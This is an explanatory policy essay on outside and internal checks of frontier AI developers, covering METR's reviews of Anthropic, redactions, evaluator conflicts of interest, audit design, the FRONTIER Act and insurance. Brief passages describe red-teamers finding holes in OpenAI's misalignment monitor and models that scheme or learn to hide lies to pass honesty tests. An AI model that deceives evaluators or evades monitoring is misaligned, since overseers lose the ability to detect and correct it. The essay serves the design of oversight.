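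Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims nobody intended). Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

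This reason for confidence could soon stop applying. In November METR reported that the model abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. By the time the October review appeared, METR had tested a newer Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5. If a company's models are safe mostly because they are weak, the company has to make the case for safety again with each stronger model. A review that arrives three months later may cover models that matter less by then.

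The review also publicly revealed that examples Anthropic had left out of its published report led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who read only the published report couldn't have known this.

Jurkovic and colleagues weren't confident that their methods would detect a higher risk, so their agreement should reassure people only a little. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and that the review had a 50% chance of detecting a high risk. A reassuring result should lower that 10% to about 5%. If the review had a 90% chance of detecting a high risk, the same result should lower it to about 1%.

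In May, METR (2026) had been blunter about an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of AI automating AI research, writing that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey about the use of its models, and METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarseness of the questions. METR's own research had shown that people answer such surveys inaccurately. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating all of it.

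These reviews show that an outside evaluator can agree with a company that the risk is low and still find the company's argument for it poor. That criticism was the most useful part of the reviews, and evaluators would have left it out if they had reported only whether they agreed.

### What Anthropic removed in November

On 5 November METR published two further documents, which drew on the private version of the August report and extensive other non-public data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. If AI helps to build its successors, those successors' abilities could grow faster than anyone can test them. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic's pace of improving its models on well-specified tasks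 had likely about doubled.

Anthropic gave the public and METR noticeably different impressions of how much AI was speeding up research. As Brinsa recounts, the public report in August said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

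METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The public statement wasn't false, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

In the second document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this from the public report, because a small change in wording hid how close the estimate was to two.

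METR's reasoning is also hard to check. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to take out "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some removals were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to keep secret.

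METR also wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. This makes the removals a greater loss, because another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence. If the evidence had clearly supported one interpretation, METR's summary would have been nearly as good as the original.

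Anthropic's reason for removing the paragraphs is respectable, because publishing a method for speeding up AI research would help its competitors and could make the race between developers more dangerous. But Anthropic would also lose a commercial advantage by publishing it, so a company that cared only about profit might remove the same paragraphs as one that cared only about safety. Outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more.

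The terms of the November assessment were also looser than the ones Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier.

| | What METR could see | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| October review | The internal risk report | Veto it or remove any part |
| November assessment | The internal risk report and extensive other data | Remove any non-public information |
| Terms announced on 15 October | Internal tools, offices and staff, much as Anthropic's own risk teams do | Remove information in set categories, but not veto the report |

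Anthropic had the most power over the October review but didn't use it. It used its power heavily in November, probably because METR had seen so much more. A review of one risk report contains few trade secrets, but an assessment of how the company does its research may contain many. Giving an evaluator better access can therefore make its report harder for everyone else to check.

The new categories should stop Anthropic from removing information merely because it isn't public. But if Anthropic can apply them to details of its research methods, it might still have been able to remove most of the November evidence.

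METR can partly make up for this by assessing the redactions itself. In its March review, METR (2026) read Anthropic's unredacted sabotage report and assessed the company's redactions against four criteria, including their scope. In the four-company pilot, METR was able to state that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. Readers still have to trust METR, but that is better than trusting the company that made the redactions.

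### Shorter visits to OpenAI

OpenAI has given METR access for specific projects. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR investigated how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal system for detecting misaligned behaviour. They found several new vulnerabilities.

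These exercises are probably the clearest practical success of outside evaluators so far. An evaluator can show that a company's monitoring has a hole, and the company can fix it even if people disagree about how dangerous its models are. But a three-week visit is too short to see whether the company fixes the hole properly, or whether managers overrule safety staff when a launch is near. Someone who works there all year is more likely to notice either problem.

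Google and Meta took part in the pilot early in the year, and METR has also worked with Amazon on pilot risk assessments.

### Is METR too close to Anthropic?

A month before Anthropic announced METR's access, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was neither independent nor large enough to act as a check on the company, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR had.

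METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the disclosure understates the problem. People would normally consider an accountant conflicted for having lived with or dated someone at the company under audit, and Gyges suspects a similar rule would disqualify METR.

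METR refuses cash from AI companies for its services but accepts free use of their models, in the form of tokens. METR says on its website that it uses the tokens for evaluations, research and engineering. Gyges points out that tokens are the main product these companies sell, and that the ones METR receives could be worth millions of dollars.

Gyges also traces METR's funding to people with a stake in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient funded the research centre that METR split off from, and later funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a think tank, that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but admits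 this is impossible to prove.

METR is also small, with about 35 employees compared with Anthropic's thousands. The six people at Anthropic are about a sixth of METR's staff. Sending teams of the same size to Google, Meta and OpenAI as well would bring the total to 24, leaving 11 people for its other work.

The last objection may be the most serious, though Gyges calls it the least important. METR's staff know that Anthropic can make them leave if they cause too much trouble. METR could hire more people and find new donors, but it can't give itself a right to stay. Gyges thinks Anthropic could at least have signed an agreement giving a real auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish.

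Gyges goes further and writes that the plan looks like an attempt to evade oversight, but gives no evidence of that intent. The comparison with bank supervisors does make it easy to expect too much. METR warned against a similar misunderstanding when it described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots that nobody should call audits.

### What METR can say in reply

METR's record is some evidence that an outside evaluator can criticise an AI company publicly without losing access. In May it said publicly that an Anthropic report didn't support its own conclusion, and five months later Anthropic gave it more access. METR criticised the company again in its October and November reviews, but in both it agreed that the catastrophic risk it examined was low. Anthropic hasn't yet had to decide how to treat an evaluator that calls one of its best-selling models dangerous.

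METR also has other funding, and reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. The RAND grant, if included in that total, makes up only about a seventh of it, and METR could probably survive without any one developer's tokens.

The social ties are harder to avoid in such a small field, where rules as strict as those for accountants could exclude nearly everyone who understands the work. Gyges suggests a more practical step: METR could hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result, which would cost very little compared with $71 million.

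*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) is the best reply to Gyges, though it wasn't written as one. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views. She thinks it is too early to talk of verifying and auditing, because companies' safety claims are too vague to verify and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. She thinks outside evaluators should work more like scientists, by thinking of ways a company might be wrong, looking for evidence and publishing as much of it as possible.

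Other scientists would then only have to trust that the evaluators weren't lying. They could judge for themselves whether the conclusions followed, and an evaluator that was too friendly with a company would be easier to spot. Cotra gives METR's Hugging Face investigation as an example. METR published its methods, though not its prompts or code, and she tells careful readers that "your interpretation of what it means is about as good as mine".

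The November assessment fell well short of that, and Cotra had accepted in advance that companies' secrets would make perfect transparency impossible. But her reply to the worry about friendly evaluators holds only to the extent that the evidence is public, because the evaluator's friendships hardly matter if readers can see the data. When Anthropic removes most of the best evidence, readers have to rely on METR's judgment, so Gyges's questions about METR's friends and funders matter much more.

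### Looking back through the training run

Apollo Research, one of the evaluators that tested GPT-6 Astra, wants outsiders to examine how a company trained a model as well as the finished model. It argues that tests of the final version won't be enough to detect scheming, in which a model hides its real aims while appearing to cooperate. Its proposed training-run assessment would cover earlier versions of the model, records of what it did during training, and the tasks, examples and rewards that shaped it. The assessment would also cover how the developer responded to warning signs.

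If a model lies openly halfway through its training and the company then trains it until it passes an honesty test, the final version will pass whether it has become honest or has only learned when to hide its lies. An evaluator who sees the earlier version knows there is something to investigate, and can check whether the company fixed the cause or just trained the model to pass.

Apollo intends to carry out these assessments, so it would benefit if they became standard. But the argument doesn't depend on Apollo, since an embedded team from another organisation could also do the work.

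Anthropic's arrangement could allow this, since the company says embedded evaluators can watch models develop during training. By early November, METR had published work on Anthropic's risk reports, monitoring, finished models and pace of research, but no assessment of a whole training run.

Apollo Research bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it, and turns down work that would misrepresent its results. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company. These financial rules wouldn't address the friendships that worry Gyges.

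Apollo also tries to share sensitive information with as few people as practical. That is hard to reconcile with employee-like access, because each evaluator who can see a developer's secrets is another person they could be stolen from. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Working on Anthropic's laptops may keep the company's secrets safer, but it could also let Anthropic see what the evaluators are investigating.

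Anthropic accepts that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. It aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support these evaluators, including who should pay and how to keep them independent.

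## How could internal and external checks on AI be combined?

METR can see a great deal inside Anthropic but can't make the company act on what it finds. Other outside checkers might be able to force a company to act but have very little information. An invented example shows roughly how much each weakness limits oversight.

Suppose a developer's internal checks catch 70% of the serious flaws in its models. If an outside reviewer gathers its own evidence and catches 60% of the flaws the insiders missed, together they find 88%. If the reviewer relies on the company's evidence, it mostly misses the same flaws and catches only 10% of the rest, for a total of 73%. Finding a flaw helps only if the company fixes it or holds the model back, so the table gives the share of all serious flaws that the company stops.

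| | Company acts on half of findings | Company acts on 90% of findings |
|---|---|---|
| Internal checks alone | 35% | 63% |
| Plus an outsider that relies on company evidence | 37% | 66% |
| Plus an outsider with its own evidence | 44% | 79% |

A company with a well-informed outside checker stops 44% of flaws if it ignores half of what its internal and external checkers find. A company with a poorly informed one stops about 66% if it acts on nearly every finding. Authority matters more here because it applies to every finding, including those of the company's own staff, while better evidence only adds flaws that staff missed. Better evidence matters more when internal checks are weak. If staff caught only 20% of flaws, the first company would stop 34% and the second 25%.

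Insiders may also check less carefully once they know that someone else will check too. If they catch 60% of flaws instead of 70%, an outsider that relies on their evidence brings the total to only 64%, which is less than the insiders would have caught alone. An outsider with its own evidence would still bring the total to 84%.

### An audit team that answers to the board

Seven of the twelve developers in the SaferAI ratings scored zero for internal audit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could set up an internal audit team. The team's head, the chief audit executive, proposes what to audit, and the board approves the list. The team can examine three levels of the company's work.

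- At the model level, auditors check whether tests of dangerous abilities reflect how the model really behaves, and whether filters reliably block harmful answers. This is the most direct check, but it needs scarce experts, can hold up a release and goes out of date fastest.
- At the system level, they check the controls around the model, such as who can reach unreleased models and whether monitoring leads anyone to act. Ordinary security auditors can do much of this.
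- At the governance level, they check who can stop a release and whether warnings reach the people who should hear them. These arrangements change slowly and cost the least to audit.

Outside evaluators have mostly worked at the model level, but the Hugging Face break-in involved weaknesses at the system and governance levels. Auditors working at those levels might have noticed that OpenAI wasn't monitoring some runs in which models could use tools, and might have found the staff warnings that executives reportedly dismissed.

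Gomez and colleagues suggest auditing different things at different intervals. They cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a yearly model-level audit would miss most of them, but a yearly review of the board's role might be enough. They also favour making an employee the chief audit executive and bringing in outside specialists for particular jobs. The company could then limit its most sensitive information to employees and still get an outsider's opinion on the rest.

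However, reporting to the board helps only if the board can stand up to management. Schuett doubted whether an audit team could stay independent in a fast-moving company led by its founders. At Meta, the auditors would report to a board that Mark Zuckerberg controls through his votes.

An outside checker can partly make up for this if it receives the internal auditors' full reports and can talk to the head of internal audit without managers present. The internal team then only has to write down what it found, which is still uncomfortable but much easier than winning the argument with the founder.

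### Who selects the outside checker?

Developers now mostly choose their own evaluators, and the White House accord lets them keep doing so. In a 2023 paper, the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" as an alternative. The government would set the result it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private bodies to achieve it. Every developer would have to hire one of these bodies but could choose which. The bodies would compete to find better and cheaper ways of checking, so officials wouldn't have to invent the tests.

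California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers' work. Certified developers would have had some protection from injury lawsuits. That would have given companies a reason to volunteer for certification, but it would also have weakened the threat of lawsuits, one of the few financial reasons they have to protect strangers. The bill didn't become law that year.

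The most developed version is a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It has three sponsors from each party and was sent to two House committees on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In mid-September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that no AI bill approved by a committee over the summer had reached the House floor.

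Bills that Congress hasn't passed lapse when its term ends in early January, so supporters will probably have to reintroduce them. By then Democrats will control both chambers. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects President Trump's administration to veto any AI regulation that passes. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan told Stanton that some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate.

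Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new official in the Commerce Department would license "independent verification organizations", or verifiers. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for testing developers' work. The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to retain a verifier continuously. This oversight would also cover models that a company uses only in-house. Smaller developers above a lower threshold would need only a yearly audit of whether they followed their own safety frameworks.

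The developer would still choose its verifier, so verifiers might compete to be lenient. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI made this criticism of a weaker bill that Anthropic had drafted, under which evaluators would certify themselves. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports his prediction that auditors would offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". A licence sets a minimum standard, but a developer could still look for a verifier that does little more than meet it.

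Congress could fix this by letting the licensing official assign verifiers, as Gujarat now assigns its pollution auditors. The official might assign a team with expertise in cyberattacks to a model whose main danger is biological, but the bill would let verifiers subcontract specialised work. Assignments of several years would give a team time to learn how a company works.

### Should the government inspect models itself?

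A government could also send its own inspectors instead of using private verifiers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one blueprint for AI rules, points out that a market of private verifiers would have to be built from scratch. With roughly five frontier developers to check, public inspectors might be faster and more independent.

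Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* argues for private auditors by analogy with financial auditing. Investors trust Walmart's figures because a private firm has audited them under public oversight, not because officials have checked them. This worked in accounting partly because thousands of listed companies need an audit every year, whereas one public agency with enough staff could audit five AI developers.

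External checks depend on the government's capacity to carry them out, a condition that may be hard to meet in the United States. A writer for the Foundation for American Innovation relayed reports that most of the staff at CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, were under a stop-work order for much of the crisis that followed the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model. They reportedly couldn't talk to other agencies. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly argues that a rule requiring models to pass government tests before release would be only as effective as the centre's capacity allowed.

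Private verifiers would also face the shortage, because they would hire from the same small group of experts. But they could pay more, and an administration that lost interest in AI safety couldn't dismiss them all. A sensible compromise, close to what the nine-industry comparison recommended, is for officials to do the tests that need classified knowledge and private bodies to do most of the rest.

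### Who pays?

The FRONTIER Act would have developers pay for their own checks. For the yearly audit, the developer and auditor couldn't hold a financial interest in each other, and the fee couldn't depend on the result. Officials would write further rules on verifiers' funding and conflicts of interest. These rules would stop a company from paying extra for a favorable report, but an auditor could still lose next year's contract by writing an unfavorable one. Brundage and colleagues want alternatives "urgently explored".

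One alternative is a pooled fund, which Anthropic has said it would prefer. If five developers each paid in $40 million a year, an independent board could spend the $200 million on checkers. A developer that disliked a report couldn't punish its author by withholding money. But if payment is voluntary, an unhappy developer can leave the fund, and the largest contributors may expect a say in how the board spends the money.

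A compulsory levy would solve both problems. Publicly traded American companies already pay one to fund the board that inspects their auditors. The FRONTIER Act also includes a small levy, but it would cover only the cost of keeping a register of developers.

### Can an insurer do the checking?

An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has a financial reason to assess a model accurately. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that lawmakers could use this incentive by making the largest developers buy cover for catastrophes. The insurer could charge careless companies more, send in its own experts or refuse to cover a company that ignored them. It could also pay for safety research and press the government for stricter rules. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though that company didn't fund the research.

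In the delay example, a company that could pay at most $50 billion waits only if $2 billion of extra testing cuts the risk by more than 4 percentage points. Suppose the law makes it buy insurance for another $150 billion, and the insurer can measure the risk accurately. Each percentage point of risk then costs the company $1.5 billion in premiums and, on average, $0.5 billion of its own money, so it gains by waiting if testing cuts the risk by more than 1 point.

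If the insurer can't measure the risk, the premium stays the same whether or not the company waits, and the threshold stays at 4 points. The company also has less reason to prevent smaller disasters, since the insurer would pay for them. Economists call this moral hazard. Compulsory insurance therefore needs good checks in order to work, as well as encouraging them.

Critics of the general idea can cite many cases of insurers doing the job badly, by charging too little to win customers or by encouraging clients to go through a checklist or hide information. In response, Trout proposes a narrow law that would encourage a single specialist insurer for the few largest developers, preferably a mutual, which its customers own. Without competitors, this insurer wouldn't have to set its prices too low. Trout would also ban developers from insuring themselves through a subsidiary.

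A mutual insurer would give each developer a financial stake in its rivals' safety, much as the Price-Anderson Act does for nuclear operators. But the developers would also control the insurer and might agree to be lenient with one another. An insurer that could pay $150 billion for a single event would be hard to find, and nobody has the accident record needed to set a fair premium. Even without knowing the true chance of a disaster, a mutual could still charge riskier members more if it could identify them.

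### Four levels of access and trust

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which are meant to show how thoroughly an outside auditor was able to investigate. Readers need to know this when an audit finds no serious problems.

1. At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular AI system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level, the best in current practice, as a starting point for frontier AI generally.
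2. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. They want the most advanced developers to reach this level soon.
3. At AAL-3, the auditor takes still less for granted in examining the company's systems, procedures and risks.
4. At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out the possibility that the company has deceived it in any way that matters. Neither this level nor AAL-3 is feasible yet.

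In the flaw example, the outsider that relies on the company's evidence is roughly at AAL-1. The outsider that catches 60% of the remaining flaws would need at least AAL-2. METR's desks and laptops at Anthropic look like a step towards that level.

Labels like these can mislead. A developer could advertise that it had passed an AAL-1 audit, and customers might not realise that this is the lowest level. The developer would also have little reason to seek a higher level unless someone required it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, with stricter requirements for uses such as defence and health.

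Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues propose attaching conditions to each audit finding, so that the finding expires automatically when those conditions no longer hold. For example, a conclusion that a model's safeguards work might expire when the developer changes the model or gives it new tools. Auditors would still review things that change slowly, such as safety culture, at longer intervals, and software would monitor for changes between reviews.

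Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier could demand any unredacted records and access to any systems and staff it reasonably needed. As written, this access is close to AAL-2. The company could set only narrow security rules, and the verifier would have to report any important limit on what it saw.

Access to records helps only if the company made them. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but objects that oversight begins too late unless companies record events as they happen. If a manager overrules a warning in conversation, an auditor with full access to the company's systems may never find out. Lawmakers could require a short signed record whenever someone cuts a test short or overrules safety staff. Some managers would still avoid writing things down, but they would then be breaking the law.

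### What would the public read?

The FRONTIER Act would give a developer 30 days to publish a summary of each verifier's report and a copy of the report itself. The developer could remove trade secrets, security details and a few other kinds of information from the copy, but would have to describe and justify what it removed. State and federal law officers could challenge a redaction as too broad. The commerce official who licenses verifiers would then read the full text and rule within 30 days.

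The trade secrets exemption might still have covered most of the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's November assessment. But an official could have read the removed paragraphs and judged whether they were trade secrets. The public would still rely on someone else's judgment, though that person wouldn't work for Anthropic or need its permission to do another assessment.

The arrangement has two weaknesses. The official would work for the Commerce Department, which also promotes the AI industry. And the public would see the verifier's criticisms but might not see its opinion on whether the company responded adequately, because that opinion goes to the department in a separate report that the bill doesn't require anyone to publish.

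### Who has to act on a bad report?

A verifier would send its report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, so managers couldn't ask for changes before officials saw it. The company would have 14 days to describe how it was responding to the recommendations, and the verifier would have another 7 days to say whether the response was adequate. The company would then have to report to the department within 30 days of first receiving the criticism.

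The bill doesn't clearly require the company to follow the verifier's recommendations, although officials could write rules on when it must. The company would have to explain itself on time or pay up to $1 million a day, but it could release the model in the meantime.

The government could step in only if the danger was imminent. A verifier that believed it was would have to tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the secretary could then suspend or restrict the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days on a full written one. Extending a final order would require a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

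These rules would be the only way for any part of the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe. They would be a clear improvement on what happened in June 2026, when officials shut down Fable 5 without publishing the order or their evidence.

But most disagreements would not meet that standard. A verifier might conclude that a company's safeguards were inadequate but be unable to show that a disaster was close. In the flaw example, these findings would go in the column where the company acts half the time.

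The bill's definition of adequate safeguards is also lenient. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model worth $100 billion to society with a 5% chance of causing $500 billion in damage would pass easily, because its expected loss is $25 billion. A delay that cost $2 billion and cut the risk by 1 percentage point would save $5 billion on average, but the standard wouldn't require it. A better rule would require companies to take any further precaution that is worth its cost.

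### Who checks the checker?

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would lose its licence if a developer it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would give verifiers a strong reason to report problems in writing. It might also encourage them to make long lists of minor recommendations, so that they could show they had warned about whatever later went wrong.

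Officials could also order a fresh assessment at any time to see whether another team reached the same result. This is the closest equivalent to the repeat measurements in Gujarat. In the earlier example, an auditor with five equally valuable clients does better by being honest when the chance of exposure is above 20%. Officials would therefore need to repeat more than a fifth of assessments, chosen at random, even if a repeat always exposed a dishonest assessment.

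Lawsuits would do little to keep verifiers honest. The bill would protect a licensed verifier from almost all claims over a catastrophe, except where someone could prove that its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Without this protection, one disaster could bankrupt any verifier, and perhaps nobody would take the job. But with it, a merely careless verifier would risk only its licence.

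Even that threat could be weak. If only two verifiers held licences and each worked for several developers, revoking one licence could leave half the industry unchecked, so officials might tolerate poor work. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, to report every year on how many verifiers existed and how independent they were. Brundage and colleagues would give supervision to a separate non-profit body modelled on the one that inspects accounting firms. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, but the government would have the final say over the body's standards.

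### Anthropic's two proposals

Anthropic proposed two very different arrangements in the autumn of 2026. The first was a leaked draft bill that Politico published in October. Hashim judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it showed that the company's business interests had overridden its stated concern for safety. The Commerce Department would have needed to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would have had to weigh the harm that blocking it would do to the developer, users and the public. Hashim credited the draft with better rules on company security.

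Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft bill put the company's older ideas into legal language and left out some of what the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and finds it inadequate, because circulating a bill means asking for what is in it. Cimino also said the company would revise the section on state laws.

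Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out the second version in November as five principles for a federal law:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test every frontier model, and the government could block its release or internal use.
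3. Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps by making companies wait before using a powerful new model to build its successor.
5. The law would moderate how fast AI's abilities grow across the whole industry.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's October draft | Amodei's November principles |
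|---|---|---|---|
| Who may check? | Verifiers with a federal licence | Evaluators that certify themselves | Government agencies or organisations they license |
| Who can block a model? | The commerce secretary, if a catastrophe is imminent | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | The government, if the risk to the public is unacceptable |
| Could states set stricter rules on frontier AI? | Mostly not | Mostly not | Yes, in most areas |

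Anthropic would gain from several of these principles. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out in September that the company was winning the AI race, and a limit on everyone's pace would make it harder for rivals to catch up. Anthropic already has embedded evaluators and waits 14 days before letting each new model work on improving later ones, so rules requiring these measures would be less of a burden on it than on its competitors. It also has good reason, after the events of June, to want the government to follow a clear legal process before blocking a model.

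Other parts of Amodei's proposal could cost Anthropic a lot. The government could stop its internal training as well as its releases. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they have followed the rules, and agrees with him. Anthropic has also put off training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment work. This is some evidence of sincerity, though a two-month delay is easier for a company in the lead.

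Karpf asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Amodei now sounds much like his critics on this question, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". The principles don't specify how much risk would be unacceptable or who would decide. Those details will matter more than the list of principles, because the October draft also had outside evaluators and a way to block models, and both were weak. Anthropic's position will be easier to judge when it supports a specific bill.

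### One release from start to finish

A hypothetical model release can show how these checks would work together. The arrangement uses the FRONTIER Act's timetable, with three changes. The regulator assigns the verifier, a compulsory levy funds the verifier's work, and the developer can't release a model while it is in dispute with the verifier.

In February, the company's risk team tests a new model and concludes that its safeguards are adequate. The internal auditors confirm that the team ran every test in the safety framework, but they also find that a manager cut one biological test from four weeks to two. They report this in a memo to both the board's risk committee and the verifier.

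The verifier has followed the model since training began, so it can run the full test itself without waiting for the company to explain how everything works. It finds that the model will help with a pathogen if a user spreads the request over many conversations. On 1 March it sends its report to the company and the regulator, recommending another month of work on the safeguard.

The company disagrees. By the 15 March deadline for its reply, its biologists have argued that an amateur couldn't do much with the answers. They estimate that the extra month would cut the chance of a disaster by 0.2 percentage points, while the verifier estimates 1 point. A disaster would cost society $500 billion, so the month would save $1 billion on average by the company's estimate and $5 billion by the verifier's, at a cost of $2 billion. Both sides are being honest, and each has drawn a sensible conclusion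 from its own estimate.

On 22 March the verifier confirms that it still considers the company's plans inadequate. The regulator has until 31 March to decide. It asks government biologists, who have classified information that neither side has seen, to repeat the disputed test, but they can't settle the question. The regulator considers the two estimates equally likely to be right, so it uses their average, 0.6 points, which makes the month's delay worth $3 billion. It orders the delay and publishes its reasons, leaving out details that would help someone misuse the model. The company can ask a judge to review the order within days.

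By then the dispute has already kept the model off the market for 30 days. If the company had started repairing the safeguard on 1 March while it argued, the repair would be nearly finished. Most companies would learn to do that, and to save their objections for recommendations that would delay them by much more than a month. But the rule also gives the verifier a lot of power, since even a poor objection from the verifier could stop a developer's sales for 30 days. The regulator would need to be able to dismiss a weak objection from the verifier in a day or two.

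If the verifier had estimated 0.5 points instead of 1, the average would have been 0.35, and the regulator would have allowed the release. The verifier would then have published its disagreement, and it would have kept its assignment because the company couldn't dismiss it. Both estimates would stay on file. After a few dozen such disputes, and some months of watching how people used the models, the regulator would begin to know whose estimates to trust.
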